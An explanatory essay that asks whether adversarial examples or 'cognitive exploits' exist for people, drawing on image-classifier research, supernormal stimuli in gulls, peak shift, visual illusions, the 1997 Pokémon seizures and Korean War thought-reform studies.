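# Adversarial examples for human minds and the idea of cognitive exploits

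## What an adversarial example is, and what one would be for a person

An adversarial example is an input, found by deliberate search, that makes a machine learning system respond wrongly. It is often a slightly changed version of an input the system handles well. In the best-known case, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice, it labels the photograph a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers have studied such inputs under this name since 2013, mostly in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

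People respond wrongly to some inputs too. Optical illusions mislead them, and advertisements persuade them to buy things they later regret. A search can find a small change to an input that changes a classifier's output. It is much less clear whether a search could find a small change to something a person would ordinarily see or read that would change the person's mind. The most extreme version of the worry is that such a change could alter a value, meaning something the person cares about for its own sake. A *cognitive exploit* is any input that changes a person's perception, choice, belief or value in a way the person would reject if they understood how it worked. Most of the vocabulary for asking whether strong exploits exist comes from the machine case, as do some of the reasons to doubt that they do.

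### How search finds what chance does not

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimization procedure to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The procedure succeeded on every image they tried. The network labelled every picture in one set of altered photographs an ostrich, though the pictures looked unchanged to a person. Random noise was much less effective than the changes found by the search. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes found by the search reduced its accuracy to zero at about 0.06, a sixteenth of the size of the noise.

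Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation but suggested that the failures sit in rare pockets close to every image. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such pockets aren't needed to explain the failures, because the simplest kind of classifier has the same weakness.

Their argument needs only multiplication and addition. A simple image classifier might multiply each pixel's brightness by a fixed number, the pixel's weight, and add up the products. It answers "cat" if the total, called the score, is above zero, and "dog" otherwise. In this example, the picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. Shifting a pixel's brightness by 0.01, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score. The effect of one pixel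 is negligible, but shifting all 10,000 this way raises the score by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. In general, the score rises by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the shift, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's shift. About half the pixels then add 0.001 to the score and the rest subtract it, so they nearly cancel. The total change is typically √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundred times less. If a photograph of a dog has a score of −2, the searched pattern can turn it into a "cat" with about a fifth of the allowed shift. A random pattern would have to land twenty standard deviations from its average, which in practice never happens. The gap widens in larger pictures, because the searched pattern's effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the random pattern's effect grows only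 with the square root. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests on ordinary and noisy pictures even though, for each picture, some change of 1% or less would make it fail.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a larger shift of 0.25 per pixel, its error rate went from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, they calculated which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error, then moved every pixel the same small distance that way. A shift of 0.007 per pixel changed the network's label for the panda image to "gibbon". Deep networks are not really linear, though, even close to a single image. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces. The worked case therefore explains how tiny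 coordinated changes can add up to a large one, but it leaves much about modern networks unexplained.

### Budget, access and transfer

A claim about an adversarial example means little without its *perturbation budget*, the limit on how far the searcher may alter the input. Given an image x, the searcher looks for a change δ, smaller than the budget ε, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer on x + δ. For small colour photographs, the usual budget lets each pixel move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that a network still gets right when strong attacks search within the budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that one standard network got 94.78% of ordinary photographs right, and 0% under attack.

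The budget is a rough stand-in for "a person would notice no difference". *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that handle both images and text, reports a user study in which participants who knew to look for alterations flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. Changes within the budget can also make people see a different object. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) tested a model that was harder to fool than most, and the changes that fooled it within the 8/255 budget fairly often altered what people saw too.

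An adversarial example must cause a mistake, but the change to the input need not be invisible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that if it had to be, people could not have adversarial examples, since any change that affects what someone sees is visible. Calling a response a mistake requires a standard of correctness. For images, Elsayed and colleagues used the label people had given the unaltered picture. Beliefs can often be checked against the facts, but values have no obvious standard.

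The difficulty of the search depends on the searcher's access to the system. With *white-box* access, the searcher can inspect the system's internals, and in the worked case can read the sign of every weight off a list. With *black-box* access, the searcher sees only the system's responses, which is slower but often enough. In the worked case, the searcher can shift one pixel at a time, watch whether the score rises or falls, and know every sign after 10,000 trials.

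People offer only black-box access, and a poor version of it. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, observe that human responses vary from trial to trial, depend on what came before, and provide no gradients (the pixel-by-pixel directions that a network's internals reveal). Suppose that each reported score in the worked case carries random error with a standard deviation of 1. A searcher who shifts one pixel at a time would need to average about a million answers per pixel to detect an effect of 0.001. Shifting all the pixels at random at once, then looking for correlations between the shifts and the scores, takes far fewer answers. With a million answers in total, the searcher would get the direction of the effect right for about 84% of pixels, enough to move the score by nearly 7. With ten thousand answers, the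 searcher would get only about 54% right, but that would still move the score by roughly 0.8, eight times what chance achieves. Noise means that a search on people needs many answers, but doesn't rule it out if their responses add up in roughly this way, which can't be assumed.

An attacker can also get around the lack of access because adversarial examples *transfer*, meaning that an input designed against one system often works on another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They took changes that fooled a network from the first half, scaled them up to a standard deviation of 0.1, and fed the altered digits to a network from the second half. It made errors on 43% of them, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single patterns that fooled a network when added to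 most natural images, and that also worked on other networks. For people, transfer would mean that someone could develop an adversarial example entirely on a machine, or on one group of volunteers, and then use it on strangers. Elsayed and colleagues tried the machine route with viewers who saw each image for less than a tenth of a second.

The main defence is *adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels and produces a *robustified network*. In Goodfellow and colleagues' first version, the error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. The method is still among the most widely used defences, according to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026). The changes that fool robustified networks also make more sense to human viewers, a side effect that *Searching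 for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists among the known properties of adversarial examples. Robustified networks are therefore better candidates than ordinary ones to stand in for people.

Even so, Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision, or at least that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. The comparison is uneven, because researchers found those perturbations by searching for inputs that fool networks, and no one can run the same search on a human brain.

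### Flaws of the model or features of the data

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and the answer affects what to expect of people. One explanation is that they are flaws in a particular model, like bugs in a program, and that better training would remove them. The other is that they exploit real patterns in the data that help with the task but that people cannot see or do not use.

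Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) supported the second account with an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes and altered each one slightly until a network assigned it to a different class. Then they relabelled the photographs to match. To a person the new labels look wrong, because a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on this collection classified 43.7% of unaltered test photographs correctly when the wrong classes followed a fixed rule, and 63.3% when they were picked at random. Guessing would give 10%. The faint changes must have carried information about the real classes. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns *non-robust features*: they correlate with the right answer in ordinary data, but a small change can reverse the correlation. This explains transfer,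 since two networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar patterns.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied with examples of the other kind. The method searched for image changes that fooled one network while ten others trained for the same task still answered correctly. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes found by the ordinary method. A network trained on the altered images with the wrong labels learned nothing useful about normal photographs. A second demonstration used images that were each all black or all white, with some pixel noise and some wrong labels. A perfectly robust classifier exists for that task, but a network that had memorized the wrong labels failed after a change of 0.01 per pixel.

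In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that both kinds exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They maintained that fixing the flaws would leave the features in place. That seems right, and transfer is the best evidence for it. As the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out, programs that different people wrote in a hurry would be unlikely to share the same bug.

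More recent work studies how networks represent features internally. A network usually represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. This is called *superposition*. An attacker can slightly change many unrelated features at once, and their small effects on the target add up, much as the pixels do in the worked case. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap in small artificial networks and found that transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for the weakness. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduces the overlap, and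 write that no explanation has wide acceptance. Superposition combines elements of both older accounts. The overlap comes from how the model compresses information, but correlations in the data determine which features overlap, so separate models end up with the same weak points.

These accounts lead to different expectations about people. If flaws are the only cause, each person has their own. Images that fool a network should then do nothing to a human viewer, and an exploit found on one volunteer should fail on the next, so each person would need a separate search. If features are the cause, a machine-made image should sway people to the extent that they rely on the same patterns, and people who grew up with similar experience should share some weaknesses. People may be unable to perceive many of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the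 possibility that human eyesight is not sharp enough, or that people cannot take in fine detail spread across a whole image. Other patterns are recognizable to people. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the changes from many networks revealed a frog shape. Successful transfer to people would thus be evidence for features, but failure would settle little because both accounts allow for it.

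Salvatore and colleagues give a reason to expect limits. They estimated how many independent directions of variation there are among the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the images it calls "cat" fill nearly the whole space of images, and every picture of a dog lies close to one of them. For natural photographs of one class, it was between 10 and 20. Across 18 networks, those with lower numbers tended to be more robust. The comparison with people is indirect, however, because the estimate for photographs covers only images that people have labelled, not all the strange images a person might confidently call a cat.

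### What would count for a person

Wichmann and Geirhos apply the technical definition to human vision most strictly. Their test starts with any photograph, such as one of some bananas, and any other class, such as "crocodile". Each pixel may change by at most 1%. The viewer looks straight at the picture for at least a tenth or a fifth of a second and chooses between the two words. They conjecture that no change within this limit will make a person answer "crocodile", and they invite others to prove them wrong. A standard network easily fails the same test. Their definition excludes hard pictures, ambiguous pictures and visual illusions because each depends on a special image, whereas networks can be fooled on arbitrary images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the idea more loosely and treats illusions as a human precursor of adversarial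 examples, since both push a system away from the inputs it normally handles. This looser usage is harmless as long as no one takes an illusion as proof that people have the weakness Wichmann and Geirhos test for.

Outside vision, an input might change four things that should be considered separately. One is *perception*, how things look or sound. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them and correctly believes they are equal. Another is *belief*. A man who hears three colleagues say that a restaurant failed its hygiene inspection may come to believe it, but the inspection record can correct him.

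A person's *choice* can change while everything else stays the same. A shopper who came in for milk picks up chocolate from the rack beside the till, though their opinion of chocolate and their wish to spend less haven't changed. If the rack were elsewhere, they wouldn't buy it. A change of *value* goes deeper. Someone starts volunteering at a hospice to please a friend, and after some years cares about the patients for their own sake and would carry on if the friend left. Neither new information nor a change of surroundings would reverse that.

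The hospice case also shows that a change of value is not necessarily a mistake. People acquire values throughout their lives and are often glad they did. Calling a change a mistake requires some equivalent of the correct label. The usual candidate is *idealized reflection*, meaning what the person would conclude about their own values with more knowledge, more time and freedom from pressure. This standard is hard to apply, partly because a thorough enough change might also alter the reflection, so that the person sincerely approves of what happened. The budget needs a new meaning too. If there were no limit on changing pixels, anyone could replace a photograph of bananas with one of a crocodile. Similarly, an upbringing or years of captivity can remake what a person cares about when time and force are unlimited. A surprising result would be a large change from a small input, such as an image,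 a page of text or a few hours of conversation.

People often use one name for two different claims about human minds. The weak claim, that some inputs make people respond badly, is certainly true, as the shopper and the Müller-Lyer lines show. The strong claim is that search could find inputs that lastingly replace a person's values. The searcher could be any *optimizer*, meaning a process that looks through options for those that score highest on some goal, such as evolution, a company's product tests or an AI system. Some writers on AI alignment argue that human values have this kind of weakness.

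Evidence for the weak claim is not evidence for the strong one. An illusion leaves choices and values alone, and a person can regret a purchase without their values having changed; the regret even suggests that they haven't. Adversarial examples for machines don't support the strong claim either, because they don't change the network. Once the perturbation is removed, the network recognizes the panda again. Tampering with the training data is a closer parallel to a lasting change of values, because it alters what a network learns. Nakkiran worked out from Ilyas and colleagues' results that imperceptible changes to every image in a training set, with all the labels left correct, could make the resulting network give systematically shifted answers, such as "bird" for a cat, 43.7% of the time. That attack requires control over everything the network learns from. People, unlike a finished classifier,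 keep learning from what they see and hear, so any input to a person is also training data to some degree, though only a small part of what they learn from over a lifetime.

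## Exaggerated signals, illusions and sensory triggers (1940s to 1990s)

Decades before anyone attacked an image classifier, biologists looked for artificial inputs that drew strong responses from animals. They searched by hand, building dummies that differed in one feature at a time, showing them to birds or fish, and counting the reactions. In machine learning terms, they had black-box access to the animals. Some dummies drew stronger responses than the real thing, and people who think human minds are exploitable often start from these results.

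### Gull chicks and oversized eggs

Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist, helped found ethology, the study of animal behaviour in nature. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948), he argued that in their inborn behaviour, animals respond to a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and ignore the rest. A male stickleback defending its territory attacks a crude model with a red belly much more than an accurate model without the red. A robin attacks a bundle of red breast feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin, because the young bird's breast is brown.

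The effects of different features also add up. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, but few chase a white paper model that glides smoothly. More chase it if it is painted dark or made to flutter, and either change can make up for the lack of the other. Tinbergen called this heterogeneous summation. The simple classifier in the previous section adds up its pixels in much the same way.

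Herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. Newly hatched chicks peck at the spot, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen and Perdeck showed chicks a series of slightly modified model heads and reported in 1950 that the most effective model was a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looked little like a gull. An exaggerated signal that draws a stronger response than the natural one is called a *supernormal stimulus*.

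Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison on a closely related species. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent, and showed them the models in random order. In 30 seconds, the chicks pecked the striped rod 21.7 times on average and a flat cardboard gull's head 17.1 times, a reliable but modest difference of about 27%. The stripes mattered a great deal. Given a choice between a plain red strip and one with three white stripes 3 mm wide, ten chicks pecked the striped one 16.3 times and the plain one 1.4 times.

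The preference also had limits. Ross-Smith tried rods from 1 to 12 mm thick. Pecking peaked at about 18.6 for rods of 3 to 4.5 mm and fell to 13.3 for the thinnest rod and 15.7 for the thickest.

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and the spot looks long. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of a head seen from underneath, which got 16.2 pecks, no better than the side view. The explanation also does not account for the white stripes, or for why chicks of species without a red spot favour exaggerated bills too. One of those species is the laughing gull, whose chicks had been tested with an extremely long, thin bill in Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. Ross-Smith found some support for the idea that the rod instead resembles the worms and small fish that young chicks eat,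 but she could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built.

Tinbergen's best-known gull result is that chicks prefer a red patch on the bill to patches of other colours, but in his original data they pecked more at a model with a black patch. He later attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, adjusted his numbers accordingly, and came to describe an experiment he had never carried out. In a companion paper, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces, ten Cate traces how later accounts came to differ from the original on when and how Tinbergen did the study and what he found.

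ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, it did not come first. When they showed every model equally often, it did, and the other models kept their order. Tinbergen's guess was therefore right, although his published evidence for it was not what it appeared to be. The chicks had lost interest in the model they saw most, so even a preferred signal weakens with repetition. The correction concerns the colour of the patch and leaves the result with the striped rod alone.

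Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, found a similar effect with eggs. He made about two hundred fake eggs and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's museum page *Baerends' eggs*, gulls ignored flat and square eggs but went to great lengths to retrieve a large one with rounded corners. The page also says that dots and colour hardly mattered, but in the full results, published in 1982, gulls preferred green eggs to brown ones and retrieved eggs more readily when the speckles were more numerous, smaller and darker. The effects of these features added together, and gulls preferred a green, densely speckled egg 50% larger than normal to their own eggs. Retrieval generally increased with size up to twice the normal length, but some gulls favoured a normal size, and Baerends's team thought the largest eggs frightened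 them.

### Why the response keeps rising

A rule can work well on every natural input and still respond more strongly to an unnatural one. Suppose that a chick pecks more at an object the redder, thinner and more strongly contrasting it is. In the nest, the parent's bill usually scores highest on these features combined, so the rule gets the chick fed. Ross-Smith made some of her rods from painted knitting needles. Gull chicks had not evolved with such objects around them, so natural selection had no opportunity to correct a preference for them over the parent's bill.

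Preferences of this kind can exist before any signal uses them. Ross-Smith's examples include a South American frog whose females prefer a mating call with an extra sound at the end, though males of their own species never make it. Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist found similar hidden preferences in simple simulated neural networks. Evolution, acting as a search process, can then produce signals that exploit such preferences. Cuckoo chicks have large, colourful mouths and intense begging calls, and by one account these stimulate the host parents more than the hosts' own chicks do, though not every study agrees. If that is right, the cuckoo is a natural case of an optimizer exploiting another animal's response rule, over many generations and without understanding it.

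Learning can produce a similar bias, known as *peak shift*, after an animal learns that one signal brings a reward and a similar one does not. The psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed an explanation in 1937. On a scale of colours numbered by shade, if a bird finds food behind shade 10 and nothing behind shade 8, the reward creates a tendency to peck that is strongest at shade 10 and spreads to similar shades. The lack of reward creates a weaker tendency to hold back, which is strongest at shade 8 and spreads in the same way. The bird's response to each shade is the tendency to peck minus the tendency to hold back.

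| Shade | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (unrewarded) | 60.7 | 60.0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 52.9 | 35.3 |
| 10 (rewarded) | 100.0 | 36.4 | 63.6 |
| 11 | 88.2 | 19.5 | 68.7 |
| 12 | 60.7 | 8.1 | 52.6 |
| 13 | 32.5 | 2.6 | 29.9 |

The numbers follow bell curves. At shade x, the tendency to peck is 100 × exp(−(x − 10)²/8) and the tendency to hold back is 60 × exp(−(x − 8)²/8). Moving from shade 10 to shade 11 lowers the tendency to peck by 11.8 points but lowers the tendency to hold back by 16.9, so the bird responds most to a shade that has never brought it food. In 1959, Harley Hanson found this pattern in pigeons. He rewarded them for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres and not for slightly longer wavelengths, and they then pecked most at around 540. In *Generalization of color by chickens* (2007), Baddeley, Osorio and Jones studied the same effect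 in poultry chicks trained on one rewarded and one unrewarded colour.

Responses to supernormal stimuli are usually inborn and peak shift is learned, but the two may not differ much. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed research on both, including studies of insects, fish and birds, and found no difference in principle. They also write in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that most changes to a familiar signal weaken the response and only certain changes strengthen it.

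The worked example also shows a limit to what a searcher can gain. The best shade, about 10.7, raises the response by only 10% over the rewarded one, and the response at shade 13 is less than half as strong. A purely additive rule, like the simple classifier's, has no such limit. The gull chicks seem to fall in between, because the features of a signal add up but each has a best value. A searcher who could adjust many features at once might therefore gain more than in this single-scale example.

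### What carries over to people

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett has made the most direct case for applying this idea to people. In "Supernormal Stimuli", an article in *The Scientist*, she argues that people manufacture exaggerated signals, such as sugary drinks, French fries and stuffed animals with huge eyes. She blames such signals for obesity, addiction to television and video games, and the violence of the past century's wars. She argues by analogy: instincts evolved when certain things were rare, industry now supplies exaggerated versions of them, and people consume too much. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the gull experiments cannot confirm it for people.

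The best experimental evidence comes from food. In a trial reported in 2019 by Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health, 20 adults lived on a hospital ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks on ultra-processed food (industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives) and two weeks on minimally processed food. The meals offered the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people ate as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, gaining 0.9 kg on it and losing 0.9 kg on the minimally processed diet. A longer British trial, published in 2025, gave 55 adults eight weeks on each type of diet, with both diets following national nutrition guidelines. They lost weight on both, but about half as much on the ultra-processed one.

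These trials show that the food changes how much people eat, but not that it works as a supernormal stimulus. Participants in Hall's trial rated the two diets as equally pleasant, which counts against that reading. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had more calories per bite, so they may have taken in more calories before they felt full.

Experiments on gambling machines support claims about particular design features better than the general claim that the machines are supernormal stimuli. Many modern slot machines return part of a stake, such as 20 cents on a one-dollar bet, with the lights and sounds of a win. Mike Dixon and colleagues found in 2010 that novice players' skin responses to these partial returns, a measure of arousal, were more like their responses to real wins than to ordinary losses. This feature misleads players, and companies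 can find others by testing designs on their customers. The general claim is still an analogy, because slot machines have no natural counterpart to compare them with.

The claim about pornography is weaker. Ross-Smith cites evidence that people prefer exaggerated versions of some physical features, which makes the idea plausible. A proper test would compare pornography with a natural counterpart, as Tinbergen compared the rod with the bill, and randomly assign people to long exposure or none. Most research on heavy use relies on surveys, which cannot separate an effect of pornography from the reasons people seek it out.

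Writers have also stretched the idea of peak shift. Derenne and colleagues note that the evidence comes mainly from laboratory work on signals that vary along a single scale, while many writers apply the idea to complicated natural signals. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* uses peak shift to explain caricature. A cartoonist exaggerates the ways Richard Nixon's face differs from the average man's, and the drawing can look more like Nixon than Nixon does. The comparison is apt, but a face varies in many ways at once, and no one has trained the viewer to tell a rewarded face from an unrewarded one.

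### An illusion and the assumption behind it

Supernormal stimuli exploit a response, while illusions exploit the assumptions that vision depends on. In a picture by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, a cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it are printed in the same grey, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter.

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on the surface and what share it reflects. If 100 units fall on the open part of the board and 30 on the part in shadow, a dark square in the open that reflects 24% sends 24 units to the eye, and so does a light square in the shadow that reflects 80%. The amount of light alone cannot show which square is darker, so the visual system allows for the shadow. On a real board it would be right, because the squares would be different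 shades. It is wrong only about the ink on the page, which people seldom need to judge.

People interpret images using different assumptions. Wiyatno and colleagues discuss the photograph of a dress that some people saw as white and gold and others as blue and black. The usual explanation is that viewers assumed different lighting, and those used to bluish light discounted the blue and saw white. Wiyatno and colleagues also report the idea that the Müller-Lyer illusion depends on growing up among rectangular buildings. If these explanations are right, an illusion transfers between people to the extent that their experience is similar, as the features account of adversarial examples would predict.

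Wichmann and Geirhos nevertheless exclude illusions from their definition of an adversarial example, because each known illusion depends on a particular pattern. In the Kanizsa triangle, viewers see a triangle that isn't drawn, but only if the notched discs around it are arranged correctly. The Necker cube, a wire cube that seems to flip between two orientations, needs a certain viewing angle. A tiny change can't turn an arbitrary picture of bananas into a Kanizsa triangle. If adversarial examples for people existed, they might count as a new kind of illusion, but that wouldn't make existing illusions adversarial examples.

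People might resist adversarial attacks because they recognize objects mainly by shape. Tiny changes to pixels can alter fine texture but barely affect an object's outline. In an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, viewers saw pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always named the shape, while standard networks chose the texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on the network's design.

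Their argument about illusions is less decisive for cognitive exploits in general, because a special pattern can still do harm. The striped rod would also fail their test, because it is not a small change to a gull's bill.

### The Pokémon broadcast of 1997

On the evening of 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which an explosion filled the screen with red and blue flashes. The colours alternated about twelve times a second for several seconds. Some viewers reported blurred vision, headaches or nausea, and others had convulsions or lost consciousness. Ambulances took 685 people to hospital, most of them children, and more than 150 were admitted. Some people had seizures later that night when news programmes replayed the clip.

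Flicker can cause a seizure without the viewer understanding or believing anything. Each flash makes many neurons in the visual cortex fire almost together. In most people, inhibition between neurons damps this activity. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, about one in 4,000, the damping can fail, and the synchronized firing then grows from flash to flash and may spread to other parts of the brain. Saturated red and large areas of bright flicker raise the risk. Knowing about the mechanism does not protect a susceptible viewer who keeps watching.

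Accounts differ on how many of the cases were epileptic. Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued in 2001 that doctors had diagnosed photosensitive epilepsy in only a tiny fraction of those affected. They attributed most of the rest to mass psychogenic illness, in which symptoms spread through anxiety, and pointed to about 12,000 children who reported milder symptoms without going to hospital. Epilepsy specialists have put the number of confirmed seizures much higher, at about 560, mostly in people with no history of epilepsy. The two sides disagree partly because they count different people. Anxiety does not easily explain the seizures on the first evening, because no one had yet heard of the danger, whereas the later complaints followed heavy news coverage.

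*Pokémon* went off the air for four months. In April 1998, Japanese broadcasters adopted guidelines that limited flashes to three per second if they contained red and five per second otherwise, restricted continuous flashing to two seconds, and discouraged stripes and spirals that fill most of the screen. Britain already had similar rules, introduced after an advertisement caused seizures in 1993. Broadcasters can check a programme against such limits before it airs because the dangerous properties are simple and measurable, but a similar filter for persuasive or manipulative content would be much harder to write.

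No one designed the broadcast to cause seizures, so it was not an adversarial example in the strict sense. But it shows that a few seconds of video can incapacitate a susceptible person, and that a rare weakness can affect hundreds of people when millions are watching.

### Drives, perception and bodily state

The seizures changed a bodily state, and Adelson's checkerboard changes how a square looks. Supernormal stimuli act on drives, and their effects are quite narrow. Tinbergen stressed that a sign stimulus affects particular reactions rather than an animal's behaviour as a whole, so a signal that dominates one response may have no effect on another. For example, male graylings chase paper butterflies of any colour but strongly prefer yellow and blue when they feed.

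Two results from birds come closer to a lasting change. Ross-Smith found that chicks pecked an ordinary gull's head 20.1 times if the other models in the experiment shared most of the rod's features, but 10.4 times if most of them shared only one. This result compares separate groups of chicks and covers only the period of testing. Baerends's gulls learned from the odd eggs they sat on and afterwards preferred to retrieve eggs of that kind, unless a strong inborn preference favored others. They were still trying to hatch eggs.

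There is less evidence from humans. In Hall's trial, the extra eating depended on which diet people were on, and no one tested whether they had come to care about anything new. Compulsive gambling lasts much longer and can crowd out work and family for years. But many gamblers want to stop, and they ask for help, which suggests that they still care about the things they are losing.

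## Thought reform, subliminal advertising and cult recruitment (1950s to 1980s)

In the 1950s, many Americans came to believe that Communist governments had found a way to replace people's convictions. The journalist Edward Hunter had introduced the word *brainwashing* into English in 1950. It translates *hsi nao* ("wash brain"), a Chinese colloquialism he had heard from people describing life under China's new Communist government.

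The Korean War, which began the same year, made the word famous. Captured American airmen confessed to waging germ warfare, other prisoners praised their captors on the radio, and 21 Americans refused to go home after the armistice of 1953. A popular theory, which Wolff and Hinkle discuss in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination*, held that interrogators had adapted Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes in dogs. The House Committee on Un-American Activities took the danger seriously enough to seek Hunter's advice, and its *Communist Psychological Warfare (Brainwashing)* (1958) records what he said.

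### Methods in the camps and prisons

The Chinese government called its programme *thought reform*. Its stated purpose was to rid people of attitudes they had absorbed from a corrupt society, so it aimed to change values as well as behaviour. Edgar Schein's 1960 paper *Brainwashing* describes the two versions that Western prisoners encountered.

Chinese staff used the milder version in the prison camps in Korea. More than 40% of the prisoners died in their first six months of captivity, from hunger, cold and untreated illness, so the survivors had strong reasons to cooperate. The staff separated officers from their men, planted informers, banned religious services and withheld most letters from home. They gave extra food and cigarettes to men who cooperated. Everyone had to attend daily lectures, many of them crude, including one in which the lecturer claimed that very few Americans owned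 cars.

The full version of thought reform took place in prisons on the Chinese mainland, where the authorities held several hundred Western missionaries, businessmen and other civilians. They told each new prisoner that he was guilty, without saying of what. Interrogations kept him awake, guards put him in chains if he seemed uncooperative, and he received no news from outside. His Chinese cellmates were further along in their own reform, and the whole cell's progress depended on his. They criticized him around the clock for weeks or months.

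The pressure on a prisoner continued if he stayed silent or confessed to something obviously invented. It eased when he found something in his real life that he could sincerely call a crime. For example, a man who had written home about a trip through farmland might decide that he had given economic information to the enemy. His cellmates then became friendly, after a long period in which he had no friends. They also appealed to values he already held. If he took up too much room while asleep, they called him selfish, and a missionary would find it hard to dismiss that criticism because he believed selfishness was wrong.

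Albert Biderman, in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*, sorted the pressures on captured airmen into eight kinds: isolation, control of the prisoner's attention, exhaustion, threats, occasional favours, displays of total power, degradation and petty rules. Violence tended to fail. Forcing a man to stand at attention, in one case for most of a week, was more effective because the pain came from his own body and he ended up struggling against himself. Biderman concluded that none of these methods was new, since police and inquisitors had used them for centuries.

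### How many changed, and for how long

Biderman studied the 235 Air Force men whom China returned after the war. Interrogators had tried to extract false confessions from about half of them. A few went through the most thorough form of the treatment, and none of those few fully played the repentant criminal their interrogators wanted.

Schein reports estimates that 10% to 70% of American prisoners in general collaborated, depending on what counts as collaboration. He found virtually no ideological conversion. Most of the men who signed a peace petition or read out a statement were trying to stay alive, or did not realize how their captors would use it.

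The civilians came closer to real conversion. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) reports Robert Jay Lifton's mid-1950s interviews with 25 of them, most within days or weeks of their release into Hong Kong. He judged that 15 were openly confused about what they believed, 8 had apparently resisted and 2 had apparently converted. One of the two was a Canadian teacher who had spent more than four years in prison and crossed the border praising her captors. When Lifton met her three months later, she was moving back towards her earlier liberal views.

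Lifton traced many of the group again three or four years after their release. Only the other apparent convert, a Jesuit priest, still held the new beliefs, though Lifton knew of one or two similar cases among scores of other prisoners. Most of the 25 had become more hostile to Communism than before their arrest. Lifton thought prison had nevertheless left its mark on them. They still felt fear and guilt from it and kept arguing against how their captors had portrayed them, though many also felt that the ordeal had made them stronger.

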